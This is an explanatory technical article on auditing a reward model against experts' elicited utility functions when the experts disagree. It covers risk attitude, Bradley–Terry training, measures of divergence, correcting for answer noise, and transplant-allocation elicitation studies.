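# Auditing a reward model against experts' utility functions when the experts disagree

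## What an audit against an expert's utility function compares

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers usually train it on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, then use its scores to train the AI system, so faults in the scores can cause faults in the system's behaviour. One way to check a reward model is to compare its evaluations with those of a qualified person, such as a physician if the system gives medical advice. The check is most exact when the physician's preferences can be represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the physician prefers the option with the higher expected value. The audit then uses that function as its standard, and any measured gap between the reward model's evaluation and the standard is a divergence.

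Physicians disagree about how much risk a patient should run or how much pain a longer life is worth, and such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. When a reward model diverges from one expert, the model may therefore be at fault, or other experts may differ from that expert in the same way. No published audit appears to carry out the whole procedure for telling these two cases apart. Most of the procedure's parts come from other fields, including decision theory, experimental economics and robotics.

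### Expected utility

Few treatments guarantee an outcome. To choose one is to choose a distribution over outcomes, such as a 90% chance of ten more years and a 10% chance of death in surgery. Decision theorists call such a distribution a gamble or a lottery. If gamble X gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

E[u(X)] = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, there is a function u whose expected value ranks all gambles as the person does. The person must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness), and the comparisons must never run in a circle (transitivity). If one outcome ranks between two others, the person must find it exactly as good as some gamble between those two (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion,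 must not change which of the two the person prefers (independence). People violate independence in well-known experiments, so a utility function is to some degree an idealised summary of an expert's choices.

An expert's preferences determine the utility function u only up to its origin and unit. If u represents those preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a, because this change preserves the order of the options' expected utilities. An expert whose scale runs from 0 to 1 may therefore have the same preferences as one whose scale runs from 20 to 120, and an auditor learns nothing by subtracting a reward model's score of 3.2 from an expert's utility of 0.59. The auditor can rescale both so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. This is a convention, but it becomes a substantive choice once anyone adds up the utilities of several experts. Ratios of utility differences don't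 depend on the convention, so whether the step from 0 to 5 years is worth more to an expert than the step from 5 to 10 depends only on the expert's preferences.

### Eliciting a utility function

An elicited utility function is one that an interviewer estimates from a person's answers to structured choices. Let the outcomes be 0 to 10 healthy years, with u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1.

A standard-gamble question fixes the sure outcome and varies a probability: "You can have 5 healthy years for certain, or a treatment that gives 10 years with probability p and 0 years otherwise. At what p are the two equally good?" If 10 years has utility 1 and 0 years has utility 0, the treatment's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the p the expert gives is their utility for 5 years.

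In a certainty-equivalent question, the gamble is fixed and the expert names the sure outcome that would be exactly as good. An example is "A treatment gives 10 years or 0 years with equal chance. How many certain years would be exactly as good?" The answer is the gamble's certainty equivalent. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) gives the general formula x_CE = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where x_CE is the sure outcome whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility.

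The running example uses three imaginary experts and a treatment gamble, R, with a 50% chance of 10 years and a 50% chance of 0 years. Each expert gives 10 years a utility of 1 and 0 years a utility of 0, so all three assign R an expected utility of 0.5. But they differ widely on how many guaranteed years would be as good as R.

| Expert | Utility of x years | Standard-gamble answer for 5 years | Certainty equivalent of R | Utility of 3.5 sure years | Prefers |
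|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/10 | 0.50 | 5 years | 0.35 | R |
| B | (x/10)^0.5 | 0.71 | 2.5 years | 0.59 | 3.5 sure years |
| C | (x/10)^0.25 | 0.84 | 0.625 years | 0.77 | 3.5 sure years |

C would give up a 50% chance of ten years for a guaranteed seven and a half months. This preference is extreme, which makes the contrasts easy to see.

Most people find it easier to pick between two options than to name a number, so experimenters often offer a series of sure amounts against a gamble and look for the point where the person switches, called the certainty equivalent. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on language models. In one experiment, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal chance, the sure amount ran from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faced each of the eleven choices 50 times. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens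 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 9.29 for GPT-5.1, compared with the gamble's average of 10. The same series of questions would work on a reward model, although the models in this experiment made choices rather than scoring text. Human answers also contain error, which *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) represents as a random term added to expected utility.

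### Risk attitude and trade-off weights

An expert's risk attitude is how far their certainty equivalents lie below or above the average outcomes of the gambles. R gives 5 years on average. A's certainty equivalent equals that average, so A is risk-neutral. B and C are risk-averse, with risk premiums (the average minus the certainty equivalent) of 2.5 and 4.375 years. An expert who wanted more than 5 sure years in exchange for R would be risk-seeking. The shape of the utility function also shows risk attitude. A straight line means risk neutrality, a curve that flattens as outcomes improve means risk aversion, and one that steepens means risk seeking (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*).

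The curve may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as such, or B's view that the tenth healthy year adds less to a life than the first. Mikaelson and colleagues note that their own measurements do not separate the two. The distinction makes no difference when predicting B's choices between gambles, since u captures the effect of both, but it matters to anyone arguing that B's attitude is reasonable or unreasonable.

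Outcomes usually have more than one attribute, and then a utility function also needs trade-off weights, which set how much one attribute counts against another. Suppose that treatments differ in healthy years and in whether they leave the patient free of daily pain. A simple additive utility function is

U = w · (x/10) + (1 − w) · f,

where f is 1 without pain and 0 with it. (The additive form is itself an assumption. It holds only if the expert's preferences depend on the chances of each attribute taken separately, and not on how the attributes go together.) Compare 8 years with pain to 6 years without. At w = 0.9 the first is better, 0.72 to 0.64, and at w = 0.8 the second is better, 0.68 to 0.64. The preference flips at w = 5/6.

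That comparison involves no gamble. Two experts with different trade-off weights can disagree about sure outcomes, and a set of ordinary comparisons can reveal their disagreement. But experts A, B and C disagree only about gambles. They agree on every comparison of sure years because each prefers more years to fewer. This difference greatly affects what a reward model can have learned.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

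The most common kind of reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the training. Each example consists of a prompt x, a response y_c that an annotator chose and a response y_r that the annotator rejected. Training adjusts the model's scores r so as to reduce the loss

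−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The loss depends only on the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and it falls as that difference grows. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, so the origin is arbitrary here too. There are other kinds of reward model, such as outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that an answer is correct. An auditor needs to know the kind in advance, because no one should expect a probability of correctness to behave like a utility.

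In the Bradley–Terry model of choice, an annotator picks the first response with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), so r₁ − r₂ is the log-odds of that choice. A 73% majority corresponds to a score difference of 1, and a 95% majority to a difference of 2.94. Treating these differences as measurements of how much better one response is requires an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that the difference between two responses' quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with its width set to one.

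*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function, even when the data is unlimited. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, not the spacing between them. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal the spacing, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that each choice probability corresponds to exactly one score difference, so the full set of probabilities fixes the scores up to an additive constant. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not have this property.

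If experts A, B and C compare sure numbers of years without error, they give identical answers, so no training method could tell which of them supplied the labels. Lazzati and Metelli prove a matching result for sequential decisions: when the consequences of actions are certain, the curvature of the utility function doesn't affect which behaviour is best. If the experts make errors that exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model, their answers do depend on the curvature of their utility functions. B's utility rises by 0.71 from 0 to 5 years but by only 0.29 from 5 to 10, so B would make more errors when comparing 10 years with 5 than when comparing 5 with 0.

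Real annotators make mistakes for other reasons. Suppose they pick the longer life only 95% of the time in both of those comparisons because they sometimes misread the question. Bradley–Terry training then places the score of 5 years halfway between the scores of 0 and 10, so a gamble with an even chance of 10 or 0 years has the same average score as 5 sure years. The reward model therefore has A's risk attitude, even if every annotator had C's.

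The same example shows one way to catch the problem. Two steps of 2.94 add up to 5.89, so the model implies that annotators pick 10 years over 0 years 99.7% of the time. If misreading holds the true figure at 95%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can reproduce the log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In Chatbot Arena votes on language models, Xing found a cyclic component larger than sampling error could explain. Passing this test would not rule out distortion, since some distortions, such as a steady taste for familiar formats, fit a set of scores perfectly. Xing also shows that comparison data alone cannot separate a small difference in value from a large one that annotators failed to notice. A response with a subtle but dangerous error may split the votes evenly,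 and Bradley–Terry training will then score it nearly as high as its rival.

Near-unanimous votes mislead in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice by accurate advice. Almost every annotator would choose the better response in both cases, so both improvements get the same score difference. They add that real datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no vote frequency to measure. They instead asked five annotators how much they would pay for each of more than 25,000 improvements. The answers were more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, and a model trained on these stated payments predicted held-out ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. This is decent evidence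 that Bradley–Terry spacing does not track strength of preference, although the annotators did not actually pay. It is weaker evidence about risk, because a stated payment matches a difference in expected utility only if the annotator's utility is linear in money, as Whitfill and Slocum assume.

Comparisons between gambles would supply the missing information. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that a utility function that only matches the order of outcomes does not usually explain choices between actions with random results, but that a function that does can be learned from preferences over lotteries. Under the expected-utility conditions, these preferences determine the function up to its origin and unit, which are arbitrary.

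*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that, with power functions like those of B and C, adding noise to utility differences can make the more cautious person look bolder. If the experts are offered 9 sure years or an even chance of 10 years or 5, all three prefer the sure years. On a 0–1 scale, the sure years are better than the gamble by 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.05 for C. If noise enters as in the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities multiplied by ten, A picks the gamble 18% of the time, B 28% and C 37%. An analyst who ranked the experts by how often they gambled would get their order of caution backwards.

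A second difficulty is that people may not weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who overweight rare accidents and feel losses more than gains, then trained two learners on their choices between robot movements. The learner that assumed expected utility did worse than the one that modelled those tendencies, which suggests the first learner mistook caution about rare accidents for a difference in the value of outcomes. The study had no human subjects, so it shows that this error can happen but not how common it is.

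When a reward model and an expert disagree about gambles, the reason may be that nothing in the training data fixed the model's risk attitude. This explanation doesn't apply when they disagree about sure outcomes. The training data may still contain some information about risk, since annotators compare texts that recommend surgery with texts that recommend waiting, and their choices partly reflect how they feel about the danger. But such texts rarely state the probabilities, and the choices reflect the risk attitudes of the annotators, who may not be physicians. The gap still matters if developers mean to use the model on risky choices, but if missing data caused it, the repair is to collect new comparisons rather than correct bad labels.

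### Three measures of divergence

The simplest measure counts reversed rankings, the pairs of options that the reward model and the expert put in opposite order. It needs no common scale, but the result depends heavily on which pairs the auditor tries. For example, if a reward model has a certainty equivalent of 5 years for R and the auditor tests R against each whole number of sure years from 1 to 9, the model disagrees with B on two of the nine pairs (3 and 4 years) and with C on four (1 to 4). The 5-year pair is a tie for the model. If the auditor had offered only 6 years or more, the audit would have found no reversals against any expert.

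A gap in certainty equivalents avoids this dependence and is in units a physician can understand. For the same model, the gap is 2.5 years from B and 4.375 years from C. An auditor can find the model's certainty equivalent in two ways. The first is to describe the gamble in words and vary the sure alternative until the model gives equal scores to a response recommending the gamble and one recommending the alternative. The second is to score only sure outcomes, average those scores using the gamble's probabilities, and find the sure outcome with that average score. The two methods can give different answers because a reward model doesn't necessarily score a described gamble at the average of its scores for the possible outcomes. The first method tests how the model treats text about risk, and the second tests the spacing of its scores, which depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

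Neither measure shows how much utility the expert would lose by following the reward model. To find that loss, the auditor subtracts the expected utility of the option the reward model ranks highest from that of the expert's favourite. Tung and colleagues call the equivalent quantity in their experiments action regret. Research on reward functions has long used the idea. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines regret as the loss, under one reward function, from following the behaviour that is best under another. It also proposed a distance between reward functions, EPIC, as a guide to regret. *STARC* (2023) later argued that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret, as STARC defines it. If the auditor can list the choices that matter, computing the loss on them directly is safer than inferring it from a distance between scores.

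The loss can be zero even when the certainty equivalents differ. A model that values R at 3.4 years is 0.9 years away from B's value, but it also prefers 3.5 sure years, as B does, so B loses nothing on that choice. The loss is measured in the expert's arbitrary unit of utility, so an auditor who wants to report it in plain terms can convert it into sure years. The following figures are for the model that values R at 5 years and therefore prefers it to 3.5 sure years.

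| Expert | Ranking reversed? | Gap in certainty equivalents | Expected utility lost | Loss in sure years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 2.5 years | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| C | Yes | 4.375 years | 0.27 | 2.875 |

The reward model is wrong about R by B's and C's standards but right by A's. Retraining it to prefer the sure years would satisfy B and C but be a loss of 1.5 years by A's standard, so no strict ranking of these two options agrees with all three experts.

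## Separating an expert's inconsistency from lasting differences between experts

The gaps in that table are calculated as if each expert's answers were exact. But B might value R at 2.5 years today and 3 years next week without having changed their mind. This inconsistency inflates every measured gap, and the gap between two experts more than the gap between an expert and a model, because both experts' answers vary. An auditor who ignores it can wrongly conclude that a model is closer to an expert than the expert's colleagues are.

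### A model of the variation in answers

Suppose that several experts answer the same questions, and that each answers some of them more than once. Let y_iqr be the answer that expert i gives to question q on the r-th asking. A standard model splits it into four parts:

y_iqr = μ_q + a_i + d_iq + e_iqr.

Here μ_q is the average answer to the question across experts, a_i is the expert's general tendency to answer high or low, d_iq is the expert's particular view of that question, and e_iqr is the part that changes when the expert answers again. For example, suppose physicians on average value R at 3 years. B's answers run 0.4 years below average on all gambles, and a further 0.3 below on this one because B has seen the operation go wrong. In the interview, B happens to answer 0.2 years higher than usual for this question. The auditor records 3 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.5 years.

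If each expert answers each question once, the auditor can estimate μ_q by averaging over experts and a_i by averaging over questions. The remaining −0.1 years is the sum of B's particular view and B's error, and asking B new questions won't separate them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks on which language models grade other systems: "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". The paper uses three runs instead.

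A second answer from the same expert to the same question separates them, because the two answers share μ_q, a_i and d_iq and differ only in their errors. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the squared difference between the answers averages 2σ², so half the mean squared difference between repeats estimates the noise variance.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, uses such estimates to plan measurements. A first study estimates how much variance comes from each source. A second calculation then predicts the error of other designs. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), those designs differ in their numbers of items, prompt wordings and repeats. Taking more samples from one source doesn't remove the error from another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that adding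 items to a benchmark doesn't reduce a judge's lasting bias towards particular systems, which only more judges can do. Similarly, asking three physicians more questions wouldn't make them representative of their profession.

Whether the general tendency a_i is a difference worth measuring depends on what the experts are asked to give. If they rate answers from 1 to 10, a low a_i may only mean that the expert is a harsh marker, and an auditor interested in rankings can ignore it. If they give certainty equivalents, a low a_i means that the expert is risk-averse, which is part of what the audit measures. Generalizability theory has a coefficient for each case, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines both for language models under different prompts. Relative reliability leaves out sources of variation that shift all scores equally, while absolute reliability includes them.

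The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that is not noise. For several experts answering one question, it is the variance of a_i + d_iq divided by the variance of a_i + d_iq + e_iqr. A value of 1 means experts differ only in lasting ways, and 0 means they differ only by noise.

### Correcting the gaps for noise

Suppose an auditor measures utilities on a 0–1 scale and finds a mean squared difference of 0.030 between one expert's repeated answers. The noise variance of each answer is then half that, 0.015. The mean squared difference from this expert's answers is 0.040 for the reward model and 0.050 for a second expert, so the model looks closer to the first expert than the second expert does.

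Let t be the first expert's stable answer, t′ the second expert's, m the model's, and σ² the variance of the noise in each expert's answers. The measured difference between the model and the first expert contains one error, so its square averages (m − t)² + σ². The measured difference between the two experts contains two errors, so its square averages (t − t′)² + 2σ². The auditor must therefore subtract σ² from the first average and 2σ² from the second.

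| Comparison | Measured gap | Noise | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and first expert | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Second expert and first expert | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The model is now farther from the expert than the colleague is. This reversal occurs whenever the noise variance is above 0.010, where both corrected gaps equal 0.030. The auditor therefore needs to know the noise fairly precisely. If errors are normally distributed, the noise estimate from n repeated questions has a standard error of √(2/n) times its own size, so it takes about 72 repeats, pooled over experts, to put an estimate of 0.015 two standard errors above 0.010. The gaps also have sampling error, which the panel tests discussed later address.

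The same figures give an intraclass correlation. The gap of 0.050 is twice the total variance of an answer, so the total variance is 0.025, of which 0.015 is noise. The correlation is 0.010/0.025 = 0.4, so most of the apparent disagreement between these experts is inconsistency. The auditor could also average repeated answers instead of subtracting the noise. Averaging three answers per question divides the noise by three, and the measured gaps are then both 0.030. With four answers the gaps are in the right order, 0.029 for the model and 0.028 for the second expert, but still too close together.

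The correction assumes that errors are independent, but they may not be. An expert who remembers the first answer tends to repeat it, so the repeats look too consistent and the auditor subtracts too little. If both experts misread an unclear question in the same way on the same day, their errors partly cancel, and subtracting the noise twice removes too much. If developers trained the model on the same answers that the audit uses, the model may have fitted some of the expert's errors, which makes it look closer to the expert than it is. The correction also assumes that both experts are equally noisy. If they aren't, the auditor should subtract each expert's own noise variance.

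### Noise and uncertainty in the model

The calculation also assumed that the model is deterministic, which is reasonable for the most common kind of reward model but not for a language model that writes out its judgement with some randomness in its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two such judges scored the same answers 50 times. Their intraclass correlations were 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores. If the model in the worked example were a judge with a noise variance of 0.010, its corrected gap from the expert would be only 0.015, and it would again be the closer one.

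*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates variances separately for two human raters and seven AI raters of essays by 30 people. An audit also needs to estimate variances separately for the experts and the reward model, because they may not be equally consistent. Even a deterministic model may give different scores to two wordings of the same gamble, so an auditor who describes gambles in words should treat wording as another source of variance.

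An auditor who can't read the model's scores has to infer its objective from its behaviour, which creates a different uncertainty. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested a method for this on language models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of text features and that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each preference.

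Many sets of weights can explain the same pairs, so Bou and colleagues estimated a probability distribution over the weights rather than one best set. They started with a broad bell curve centred on zero. As they updated it with five rounds of data, the distribution narrowed and its predictions improved. When they used the average weights from the first round as a reward for further training, the model became less toxic partly by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. The average weights from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original classifier did, without these faults.

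The narrowing by itself is weak evidence that the method found the right objective, because with a bell-curve approximation and the Bradley–Terry formula, new comparisons can only narrow the distribution, even if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features. The training results are better evidence, but they concern one simple objective that the researchers already knew. More usefully for audits, uncertainty about the reward rose sharply as texts became less like the training data (a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of distance). An auditor who infers a model's utilities in this way should subtract both the variance of the estimate and the expert's noise from the model–expert gap, and should expect the estimate's variance to be largest on unfamiliar cases.

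### How consistent people are

Some of the best evidence on repeated answers to moral questions in medicine comes from studies of kidney allocation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients and their features reordered to make the comparisons harder to recognise.

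In the larger study, participants stuck to their usual choice of patient 99.0% to 99.6% of the time when nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial cases. These figures allow a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation. In one controversial case, 52.9% of answers favoured the first patient, so the total variance is 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.249. A participant who makes their usual choice with probability p has a noise variance of p(1 − p), which averages about 0.097 given the reported mean and spread of p (86.4% and 14.4 percentage points). Inconsistency therefore accounts for about 39% of the variance in that case, and for 42% and 44% in the other two. The rest reflects lasting differences between participants, so a single round of answers would have overstated how much they disagreed.

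Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time on average. They changed more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs between the patients, and when a model of their other answers implied that they found the choice close. A noise estimate from easy questions would therefore be too low for hard ones, which make up most of an audit of contested choices. The auditor should repeat the questions on which the conclusion depends.

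Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models' predictions agreed less as the sessions grew further apart. Pure noise would not produce this pattern, so some participants were changing how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others varied without any clear direction. Relying on fewer features could reflect fatigue or a considered view that the other features don't matter, and the choices alone don't show which.

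An auditor can at least measure how much of the variation is slow change by asking some questions twice in one session and again weeks later. In the earlier example, suppose the mean squared difference of 0.030 came from interviews a month apart, and the mean squared difference between repeats within one interview is only 0.016. The within-interview noise variance is then 0.008, and subtracting that instead of 0.015 gives corrected gaps of 0.032 for the model and 0.034 for the second expert, so the model is again closer. Before calculating anything, the auditor has to choose whether the standard is the expert's average view over the month, which requires subtracting 0.015, or the view the expert held at the interview, which requires subtracting 0.008.

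The kidney studies didn't require participants to be physicians, and participants chose between patients rather than between gambles. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine professionals who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Three were researchers in language technology and six were from the IT industry. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, but it may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth. The result shows that experts' standards can shift, but it is poor evidence of how much they usually do.

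It also suggests a limit on how closely any model can match an expert's scores. Lin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, reproduce each expert's scores by giving it examples, retraining it, and editing its weights directly. The best method for each expert matched between 23% and 46% of that expert's scores. Among the experts who scored again, a perfect copy of an expert's first-round scores would have matched only 37.5% of the second round. The best models for four of the nine experts exceeded that rate, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of proposals. Still, an auditor who saw 40% agreement and blamed the model for the other 60% could be badly wrong.

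Lin and colleagues also asked the experts what standards they use, and added the stated criteria to the information used to edit the model. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some criteria may be later rationalisations. The editing method may also work badly with longer text. Either way, an expert's description of their own standard is not a safe substitute for measuring it.

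### Bias from the elicitation method

Repeating a question reveals only errors that vary between repeats. If a way of asking pushes an expert's answers in the same direction every time, the answers will be consistent and the bias will look like a lasting view. Methods for eliciting utility functions have biases of this kind. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker reported in 1985 that standard-gamble and certainty-equivalent questions, which should give the same utility curve, gave systematically different ones.

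One cause is the misweighing of probabilities that Tung and colleagues built into their simulated users. Suppose that B's utility for x years is still (x/10)^0.5, but that B treats a 50% chance as if it were 42% and a 90% chance as if it were 71%, which is about what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. B's certainty equivalent for R is then the number of sure years with utility 0.42, which is 1.8 years instead of 2.5. In the standard gamble against 5 sure years, B demands a 90% chance of success instead of 71%. An auditor who assumes expected utility will fit a different curve to each answer.

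Trade-off questions avoid this bias by using the same probabilities throughout. The interviewer asks how large x must be for an even chance of x years or nothing to be as good as an even chance of 1 year or 3 months. B answers 2.9 years. The interviewer then replaces the 1 year with 2.9 years and asks again, and B answers 5.7. Both times, B gave up 3 months in the bad case in return for more years in the good case. The increases from 1 to 2.9 years and from 2.9 to 5.7 years must therefore add equal utility, however B weighs a 50% chance. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed this method in 1996. But each answer is used in the next question, so an early error affects all the later answers.

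| Question type | B's answer | Utility curve the auditor fits | Certainty equivalent of R on that curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble for 5 years | 90% | (x/10)^0.15 | 0.1 years |
| Certainty equivalent of R | 1.8 years | (x/10)^0.40 | 1.8 years |
| Trade-off | 2.9 and 5.7 years | (x/10)^0.50 | 2.5 years |

In this example, the three methods' results for B differ by more than B and C differed in the earlier table. An auditor who used standard gambles for B and trade-off questions for C would wrongly conclude that B is more cautious than C. Using one method for all experts prevents this error, but it can still make a sound model look like an outlier. A bias that all the experts share largely cancels when the auditor compares them with one another, but it remains when the auditor compares them with a model whose scores don't have it.

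The auditor can reduce this risk by asking the model and the experts the same questions. To measure it, the auditor can use two methods with each expert and treat the method as another source of variance. The auditor may still not know which curve to use, because B really would accept 1.8 sure years in place of R, but B's trade-off answers imply a value of 2.5. If someone explains the distorted probabilities to B and B considers them a mistake, 2.5 is the better standard.

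### The heart-transplant study

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) elicited utility functions from 26 people and used them to design a policy for allocating donor hearts. It is one of the closest existing studies to the elicitation an audit would need. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates, but they were not a clinical panel.

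Participants compared the results of whole allocation systems rather than individual patients. In one question, the second option offered 10.4 life years gained per donor instead of 9.7 and better survival on the waiting list, but fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or say that it was too close to call. Zilberstein and colleagues assumed that utility is a weighted sum of six objectives, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Each answer rules out the weights that would imply the opposite preference, and the algorithm picks further questions to narrow down those that remain. The 26 participants who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the study left them out, so those who finished may be more patient or consistent than most.

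Each participant then answered 10 random questions as a check. The fitted utilities predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". The figure rises to 91.2% if predictions also count as correct when the participant's choice was at most 0.1 worse on the fitted utility scale. Three language models given the participants' earlier answers and written explanations did no better than the weighted sum, which is some evidence that a more complicated utility function wasn't needed. Participants' weights varied widely.

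| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

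The standard deviations reflect elicitation error as well as disagreement about values. The study reports no repeated questions, so its data can't separate the two. The check questions can't separate them either, because a wrong prediction may come from an inconsistent participant, inaccurate weights, or a utility function that isn't a weighted sum. The algorithm also chose questions based on earlier answers, so participants saw different questions. An auditor therefore could not use their answers to estimate the average answer to each question or any participant's particular view of it.

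The algorithm's accuracy guarantee assumes nearly error-free answers, with errors of at most 0.01 in utility during the cutting phase. A larger error can permanently rule out the participant's true weights. Zilberstein and colleagues simulated participants whose answers contained random errors of up to 0.1 in utility. The fitted weights missed the true ones by less than 0.35, on a scale where the squared weights add up to 1. On the same scale, the standard deviations in the table imply that real participants' weights were typically about 0.55 from the average. Variance depends on squared distance, so errors like those in the simulation could explain up to about 40% of the variance between participants (0.12 out of 0.31). This estimate is rough, and the true share could be higher because 8.8% of the check answers contradicted the fitted utilities by more than 0.1.

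The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match with a donor, averaged 0.10. Its standard deviation was larger than that, so a few participants must have had weights far above the average. They may care a great deal about these patients, or a few careless answers may have led the algorithm to infer the wrong weights. An audit should treat a reward model that gives these patients little weight very differently in the two cases.

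The study's policy results are much less sensitive to such errors. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights. Independent errors mostly cancel in an average of 26 people, so the mean weight on life years is accurate to about 0.03 even if individual weights are not. They trained a policy to maximise the averaged utility and tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility that an allocator with perfect foresight could have reached, compared with 66% for the current US policy. It did better than the current policy on five of the six objectives and worse only on distance, which had the smallest weight. But a policy that considered only life years reached 92%, so quite different weights would have produced most of the improvement.

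The elicitation method may also have affected the weights. When the US transplant system developed its newer allocation rules, it asked people directly which patient attributes should matter more, and other researchers have asked which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking such questions confuses the means of allocation with its ends. They asked only about system-wide outcomes, so their results don't show how much one person's weights would change with the method. Their questions also didn't involve gambles, so the answers can be used to estimate trade-off weights but not risk attitudes. Asking each participant the ten check questions a second time would have added 260 answers to the roughly 1,300 the study collected and given a direct estimate of the noise.

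## Separating disagreement about facts from disagreement about values

A physician's choice between treatments depends on how likely the physician thinks each outcome is and how much the physician values it. Two experts with the same utility function may keep giving different answers because their forecasts, the probabilities they assign to the outcomes, differ. Repeating the question therefore doesn't show whether they disagree about facts or values. Evidence can settle a disagreement about forecasts, so an auditor who mistakes one for a disagreement about values may excuse a reward model that is wrong about medicine.

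### How a forecast can look like a utility function

Suppose a fourth expert, D, has the same utility function as B, (x/10)^0.5. A patient can choose between 3.5 sure years, which have a utility of 0.59, and an operation that gives 10 years if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Nobody has stated the chance of success. B thinks it is 50%, so the operation has an expected utility of 0.50 and B recommends the sure years. D thinks it is 70%, so the operation has an expected utility of 0.70 and D recommends it.

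If the auditor asks D how many years of life for certain would be as good as the operation, D answers 4.9, the number of years with utility 0.70. An auditor who assumes that D had a 50% chance in mind will fit the curve (x/10)^0.97, which is almost A's straight line, so D will look risk-neutral despite being exactly as cautious as B.

Different forecasts can also hide a real difference in utilities. An expert with utility (x/10)^k who expects success with probability p has a certainty equivalent of 10·p^(1/k) years. If A (k = 1) forecasts 25%, B (k = 0.5) forecasts 50% and C (k = 0.25) forecasts 71%, all three would answer 2.5 years, so one answer can't determine both p and k.

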